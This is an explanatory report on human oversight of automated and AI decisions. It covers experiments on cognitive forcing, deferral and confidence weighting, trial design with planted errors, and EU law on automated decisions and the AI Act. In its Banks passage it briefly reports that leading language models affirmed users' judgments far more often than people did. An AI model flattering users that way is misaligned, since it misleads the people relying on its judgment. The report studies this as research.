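The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear way to seek review, providing plain-language explanations, and publishing the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit automated systems.

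The cases compared here are unlikely to be typical. Companies that let researchers run randomised experiments are probably better managed than most, and the public learned about MiDAS and Robodebt because they failed badly enough to end up in court. Nobody has taken a representative sample of automated decisions, so the proportion that go wrong is unknown.

Even so, an inexpensive test would have revealed both failures. Before sending 20,000 letters a week, Australia's department could have picked 500 discrepancies at random and had officers investigate them as they used to, by asking employers for pay records. The results would have shown the share of false debts to within about four percentage points. The department had run pilots in 2015, but it launched the online system without properly evaluating them.

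## Which ways of dividing the work reduce errors?

Michigan and Australia let a rule decide almost every case, while most of the courts and hospitals described earlier gave people advice and left every decision to them. Several designs lie in between. Some are meant to help people use advice better, for example by making them think first. Others divide the cases between people and AI, or combine their separate judgments by a fixed procedure. These last two approaches have done better in tests so far, though hardly any of those tests took place in a working institution.

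### Making people think first

Making people answer before they see the AI's advice, as in the heart-sound trial, is one form of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms online with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals, and for each one they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

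In one version of cognitive forcing, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds to see it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

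| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing helped people a lot on meals where the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that cognitive forcing also made people reject some good suggestions. Because the AI was right for 75% of meals, this loss nearly cancelled out the gain.

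If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had responded in the same way, cognitive forcing would have lowered their accuracy by about four points. This suggests that forcing makes more sense when the AI is often wrong, or when following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Reviewers disagree about the later evidence on cognitive forcing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts it among the methods with positive effects, while *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which it made automation bias worse. Cognitive forcing didn't protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial from a failing AI.

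Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait per scan would add 100 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 200 scans. The technique may help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of participants who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance.

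### Alerts without recommendations

An AI can also tell people that a decision matters without telling them what to choose. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, including 36 masters, from 55 countries. In some games, a chess program showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

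Players did better when they were shown the best move or given an alert than when they had no help. Seeing the best move helped more than an alert at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Alerts improved the later moves as well. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move from an alert alone, while weaker players got less.

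Poulidis and colleagues think that recommendations interrupted players' own thinking and reduced their effort. Another possible explanation is that a move is rated optimal on the assumption that optimal moves will follow, and a person may not find them, as Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A player who follows a recommendation to sacrifice a piece can end up in a winning position that they don't know how to play. Similarly, a doctor who follows a recommendation to use an unfamiliar drug may not know what to do when the patient reacts badly.

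Alerts are a poor choice when there is no time to think, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. They also depend on the system correctly identifying critical moments. Chess programs are extremely good at this, but hospital systems raise many false alarms, and doctors who get too many start to ignore them. If the system misses a critical moment, people may relax because they have seen no alert, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did.

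### Showing advice only in some cases

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI predictions helped radiologists with some cases and harmed them with others, so hiding some predictions should have reduced errors. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to hide predictions in a fact-checking task. They first showed 1,501 people statements based on Wikipedia, along with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants could search the web before judging each statement true or false.

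The researchers used these results to predict how well different arrangements would work, then tested five of them on 2,000 new people. The table also includes the result for GPT-4o alone.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
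| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% |

Hiding the AI's probability from people brought no benefit here. When people decided every case, advice clearly helped, and a rough probability worked as well as an exact one. But once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, advising people on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The improvement over advising people on every case came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about.

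The fact-checkers' results may differ from the radiologists' because the two groups misjudged the evidence in different ways. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The fact-checkers gave them about the right weight but were overconfident in their own findings. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's predictions would raise it by only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their abilities but trust the advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that a rule for hiding AI advice designed for fact-checkers, or even for another hospital's radiologists, will suit its own staff.

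### Learning to defer

The last two arrangements in the table are forms of partial delegation. In learning to defer, a system uses past cases to estimate both its own chance of being right and a person's, then passes on the cases that a person should decide. The AI should decide a case if:

AI's chance of error × cost of an error < person's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of the person's time

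Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a person's review costs $10. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right and people are right in 94% of similar cases, the expected cost is $100 with the AI and $60 + $10 = $70 with a person, so a person should decide. If the figures are 95% and 95.5%, the costs are $50 and $55, and the AI should decide even though it is slightly less accurate. (If false positives and false negatives do different amounts of harm, the calculation needs a separate cost for each.)

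The fact-checking experiment shows why the system needs estimates of people's accuracy as well as its own. The table gives the estimated accuracy for three groups of statements, assuming the AI gives the same answer for every statement in a group.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person without advice | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 76% | 61% | 73% |
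| 40% to 68% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Above 68% | 81% | 74% | 79% |

People should decide the middle group because they are right more often than the AI on those cases. People are not always more accurate on cases the AI finds hard. If they had been right only 55% of the time on the middle group, the AI should have decided those cases too, despite its uncertainty.

The best division also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that people should decide would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. Deferring to people would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over the new model alone, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. If the new model instead advised people on every statement, they would get 83.0% correct, compared with 86.4% for the model alone.

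These are predictions based on how people did in 2024, and mistakes in the database make them less reliable. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. The model's real error rate may therefore be closer to 5% than to 14%, and a gain of 0.4 points is too small to trust.

Deferral is most vulnerable when conditions change. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 scans a year alone and is right 99% of the time. A new scanner then lowers its accuracy to 97% but not its confidence. Its errors rise from 100 to 300 a year, and no radiologist sees any of them. If the hospital sent a random 500 of these scans to radiologists, they could find about 15 errors, compared with about 5 before the change, which should be enough to raise suspicion.

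People may also judge the remaining cases differently. If an AI clears 60% of mammograms and almost none of those show cancer, cancer becomes about 2.5 times as common among the scans left for radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists could then unconsciously change their threshold for flagging a scan. If they do, accuracy figures from an ordinary mix of scans may no longer apply.

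### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another design keeps a person involved in every case but doesn't ask them to judge the AI's advice. In Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the procedure has three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

At least one person has therefore supported every final decision. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *m* and all errors are independent, then:

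- accuracy = h² + 2hm(1 − h)
- human judgments per case = 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. The tree is then right 91.2% of the time (0.64 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.2). The first person and the AI disagree in 29% of cases, so the average case needs 1.29 human judgments. The tree is more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needs fewer human judgments, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

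But errors are rarely independent. Berger and colleagues model this by assuming that the others sometimes copy the first person's answer. The right-hand columns below assume that they copy half the time, and that the AI is right 90% of the time when it doesn't copy, which keeps its overall accuracy at 85%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy, independent | Human judgments | Accuracy, half copied | Human judgments |
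|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 89.6% | 2.32 | 82.4% | 2.16 |
| AI alone | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91.2% | 1.29 | 83.2% | 1.13 |

With these correlated errors, the tree still does slightly better than the majority vote but worse than the AI alone. It also needs less human work, but partly because the first person and the AI now make the same mistake in 11% of cases instead of 3%, and no second person checks the cases where they agree. With copying, the tree beats the AI alone only until the AI's accuracy passes 83%, compared with 94% if errors were independent.

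Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in recorded judgments from six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points in all six, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, even on rearrests, where it was only slightly more accurate than a person.

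This makes the tree attractive where the law or public trust requires a person's agreement, especially if several people already judge each case. It could save work at a hospital where two radiologists read each mammogram, but would add work where only one does. The hospital can also adjust the AI's cut-off for flagging a scan as suspicious. Two people must agree to clear a patient if the cut-off is so low that the AI flags every scan, and two must agree to recall a patient if it is so high that the AI flags none.

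The researchers simulated the tree from judgments that people had already made, so they haven't shown how people would behave when using it. A second radiologist who knows that every case they receive is disputed may read more carefully, or may guess which answer came from the AI. The institution should hide both earlier answers from the second radiologist.

### Weighting answers by confidence

The tree treats a hesitant answer like a certain one. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use a formula that takes confidence into account. In simplified form, for a choice between answers A and B, it is:

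log(odds of A) = w₁ × AI's confidence + w₂ × person's confidence

Confidence counts as positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. Past cases with known answers determine the weights w₁ and w₂.

Researchers tested a formula that combines human and model judgments, weighting each by confidence, with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Each expert and model had to tell a real summary of a study from one with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's judgment improved every combination of models. When the formula ignored confidence, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. In a second task, recognising objects in distorted images, adding people also improved teams of more accurate machines, but weighting by confidence made no difference.

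A weaker judge can help if they make different mistakes from the stronger one and are more confident when they are right. Suppose an AI gives answer A a 70% chance and an expert gives answer B a 90% chance. If their evidence is independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds of A are (70/30) × (10/90) = 0.26, or a 21% chance, so B is the better choice. But if the expert is right only 65% of the time when claiming 90%, the odds of A become (70/30) × (35/65) = 1.26, and A is the better choice.

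That degree of overconfidence is realistic. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. A formula can correct for someone who is consistently overconfident, but not for someone whose confidence relates to their accuracy differently from day to day. People might also exaggerate their confidence once they learn that confident answers count for more.

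The weights come from past results, so the formula works only while new cases resemble the old ones. An institution therefore has to estimate the weights again when it replaces its software. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that weren't too far ahead of the experts, and expect people to add less as models improve. In the fact-checking experiment, the best statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases.

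### How to run a fair trial

To learn which design suits it, an institution should start by assigning cases to designs at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists instead chose whether to read each scan with the AI software, and could already see whether the AI had classified it as normal. Some used the AI software for the scans classified as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The AI group therefore received too many easy scans, and the researchers had to change their analysis.

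Randomly assigning each case can still give misleading results if advice on one case affects the next, as it did in chess. A hospital could instead randomly assign each radiologist's whole list for the day to one arrangement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 cases in each group, or more if cases on the same list tend to go wrong together.

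*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a smaller study whose design a hospital could copy using written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 228 physicians to one of three kinds of AI advice. Each physician decided how to treat four to six patients, with no AI advice for one chosen at random. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment before recruitment began, so the results could not influence the standard, and even treatments that no patient had received could be scored.

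In a trial of AI advice, some participants should record an answer before they see the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the standard procedure, in which people give an answer, state their confidence, see the AI's answer and then decide. Comparing their first and final answers shows how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. But answering first may change how people use the advice, so the trial also needs a group that sees the advice immediately, as staff would in practice, and a third group that never sees it.

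The AI should meanwhile judge every case in the background, using a cut-off the institution set beforehand. This takes very few extra resources and provides the AI-alone comparison. The institution should also decide in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, and record how long people spend on each arrangement, including time spent settling disagreements.

Accurate software makes too few mistakes for a short trial to show whether people catch them, so the institution should add some deliberately. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced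 radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

An error rate of 30% is far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and people may respond differently when errors are rare. A hospital should therefore plant a few errors among many correct suggestions, using old scans with known outcomes so no patient is at risk. With a hundred planted errors spread across all its radiologists, the hospital could estimate the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points. Repeating the test after each software update would show whether they still catch the new version's mistakes.

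## What does a human decision-maker protect besides accuracy?

Many people would object to letting software decide who should leave jail before trial, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges. They might want someone to answer for the outcome, or want defendants to have a hearing. They might also think courts have aims that the software's score leaves out, or worry that nobody could stop the software if it went wrong. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't all require a person to decide every case.

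### Who answers for a mistake?

A judge who jails someone usually has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Nobody can question or dismiss software. When software decides alone and makes a mistake, the agency may blame the company that built it, and the company may blame the agency for misusing it.

But someone can be responsible for a system without deciding each case. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes even though none of its employees chose to let a particular car crash. A court could likewise hold a named official responsible for buying the software, setting its cut-off and checking its results, since those choices affect far more people than any one bail hearing.

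Adding a person to each case can direct blame at someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Early explanations of the accident put much of the blame on the operators.

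Operators can also be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, which fits Elish's pattern. However, investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

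Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. Before blaming an overseer, an institution should ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to decide differently. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had at most a minute to decide, and their screen showed a misleading symbol.

### Hearings and aims that a score leaves out

A defendant may know something that isn't in the file, such as that they missed court because they were in hospital. Many people also think that someone facing jail deserves a hearing even if it won't change the result, because a court that refuses to listen shows them no respect.

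Human decision-makers often do little listening, though. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and many of Michigan's fraud investigators followed the same rules as the computer. An AI interviewer could give everyone as much time as they wanted. For a claimant who only needs to correct a wrong date, that may be better than waiting weeks for an official. It is a poorer substitute for someone asking for mercy, who may want it from a person who understands what the punishment would mean.

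Courts and agencies also care about things their scores don't measure. A bail score predicts missed court dates and new crimes, but a judge may consider that the defendant would lose a job or a home if jailed.

Outsiders can't easily distinguish a decision-maker's unstated aim from prejudice or a whim. Restaurant inspectors ignored an algorithm's rankings partly to serve their department's other goals, but doing so didn't improve the department's results. A court that wants to protect defendants' jobs could instead write that aim into its formula or choose a more lenient cut-off. The public could then examine and dispute either choice.

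Rules can't anticipate every case. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, discusses the tension between rules, which treat similar cases alike, and discretion, which lets officials respond to unusual ones. A 14-day deadline for replying to a letter usually seems reasonable, but not when the recipient is in a coma. Any official who learned of this would see that the deadline shouldn't apply, even if nobody had written an exception.

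### The power to stop a system

Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, so someone must be able to switch it off. But the person who approves each case may be badly placed to see that something is wrong. Few of the people who worked with the heart-sound AI noticed that it had got worse. A manager who checked a random sample of its answers every week would have had a better chance of noticing, without taking part in decisions about individual patients.

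To stop using a system, an institution also needs another way to do the work. Suppose a hospital lets software clear 60% of its mammograms and cuts its radiology staff to match. If the software fails, switching it off would leave the remaining radiologists with 2.5 times as many scans, and women could wait months for results. A hospital that wants to be able to switch the software off has to pay for spare staff, or arrange for another hospital to help, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

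### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects some of these interests by law. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as an automatic loan refusal can. The right has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
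- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

A right to ask for human review protects only the people who use it. In Michigan, people appealed in 7% of fraud cases. If 7% of people contested their decisions, and those with wrong decisions were no more likely to do so than anyone else, even a perfect reviewer would correct only 7% of the mistakes.

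Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

It is less obvious who made the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that predicts whether someone will repay. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA declined to give details, citing trade secrecy, and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

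The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 of the GDPR by treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision.

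That would also have left borrowers without an explanation. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA had that information, but a bank that bought its scores might not have.

Under this ruling, a system that is formally advisory can count as the decision-maker because of its influence. But the court inferred that influence from a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". That finding is an agreement rate, which can be high even when the score changes few decisions, as in Dane County. The court also didn't say what percentage counts as "strongly", so a bank that follows a score in 70% of cases can't be sure whether the ruling applies.

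Lawmakers may change Article 22. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments wanted to keep that structure, according to an April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Barczentewicz, who supports lighter data rules, complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council's May draft moved this point into a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage.

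The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a final text.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

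These rules don't generally require a person to approve each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the amount of oversight depends on the risks, the setting and how independently the AI operates.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, judging by Skitka's flight simulator experiments. Regulators would learn more by asking developers what share of planted errors overseers catch.

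Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
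| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

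### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks policies that require human oversight of government algorithms ask people to do something they can't. He examined 41 of them. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, but an agency can comply by adding a token reviewer. Others stress that officials may override the algorithm, but they often do so when it is right. A third group asks for "meaningful" oversight, for example by requiring explanations, which haven't reliably helped people judge an algorithm's advice.

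Green argues that ineffective oversight is also harmful because it makes flawed tools seem acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, even though its developer kept the calculation secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disagree with the score.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's security video. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. That may have been fair, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to use software that made such mistakes.

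Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after winning approval through a democratic process. Neither Michigan's fraud system nor Robodebt could easily have met the first requirement.

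The evidence on oversight is more mixed than Green suggests. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County partly compensated for faulty scores, especially those that were too low. This weakens the claim that people can't check an algorithm's output, but it supports his demand for testing, because nobody could have known in advance that these workers would do better than the doctors using the failing AI.

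Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on the new system, while existing human decisions continue without a similar test. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 90% of judges did worse than the bail tool. If a court spends three years proving that a better arrangement works, defendants and victims are subject to worse decisions in the meantime. It would be fairer to test both arrangements and require the court to justify whichever it keeps.

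Public approval may not protect unpopular groups. Voters who think benefit claimants are cheats might welcome a harsh fraud detector. Even if voters approved it, independent courts and published error rates would still be necessary.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that human oversight often fails but thinks the usual focus on one person and one machine is too narrow. People learn to judge cases by talking to colleagues, to the developers of their tools and to those affected by their decisions. AI can weaken these relationships, because someone with a confident answer on screen has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites research in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did.

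The Colorado child-protection teams, who seem to have used their tool well, fit Banks's theory, but the pairs of students in the flight simulator don't, so having a colleague present isn't enough. Neither experiment tested the theory directly.

### How people judge human and automated decisions

Whether people accept automated decisions depends partly on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which Americans considered algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules. They considered algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition and they found it dehumanising for a machine to judge people. According to the review, research on perceptions of algorithmic fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies.

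The Filipino job applicants' preference for an AI interviewer may not contradict that experiment. They may have been happy for AI to ask the questions because human recruiters still decided whom to hire, and some may have found the AI interview more convenient.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large German savings bank real money to invest in personal loans. After making a first choice, customers were randomly assigned to receive advice from either an AI or a banker who had seen the AI's advice and had the final say on what to recommend. A third group received the banker's advice without learning that AI had played a part.

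The bankers changed some of the AI's advice without lowering its average quality. Customers followed the bankers' advice more closely than the AI's, especially for risky loans, and earned more as a result. They followed it about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI, which suggests that they weren't responding to the combined skills of banker and machine. An online experiment suggested that a human adviser mainly inspired emotional trust.

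This trust is a benefit of keeping a person involved, because good advice is useless to someone who ignores it. But it could also lead customers to follow bad advice, and a bank could exploit it by putting a banker's name on recommendations that no banker had checked. Because the customers were free to ignore the advice, the experiment can't show whether defendants or benefit claimants, who have no such choice, would accept an unwelcome decision more readily from a person.
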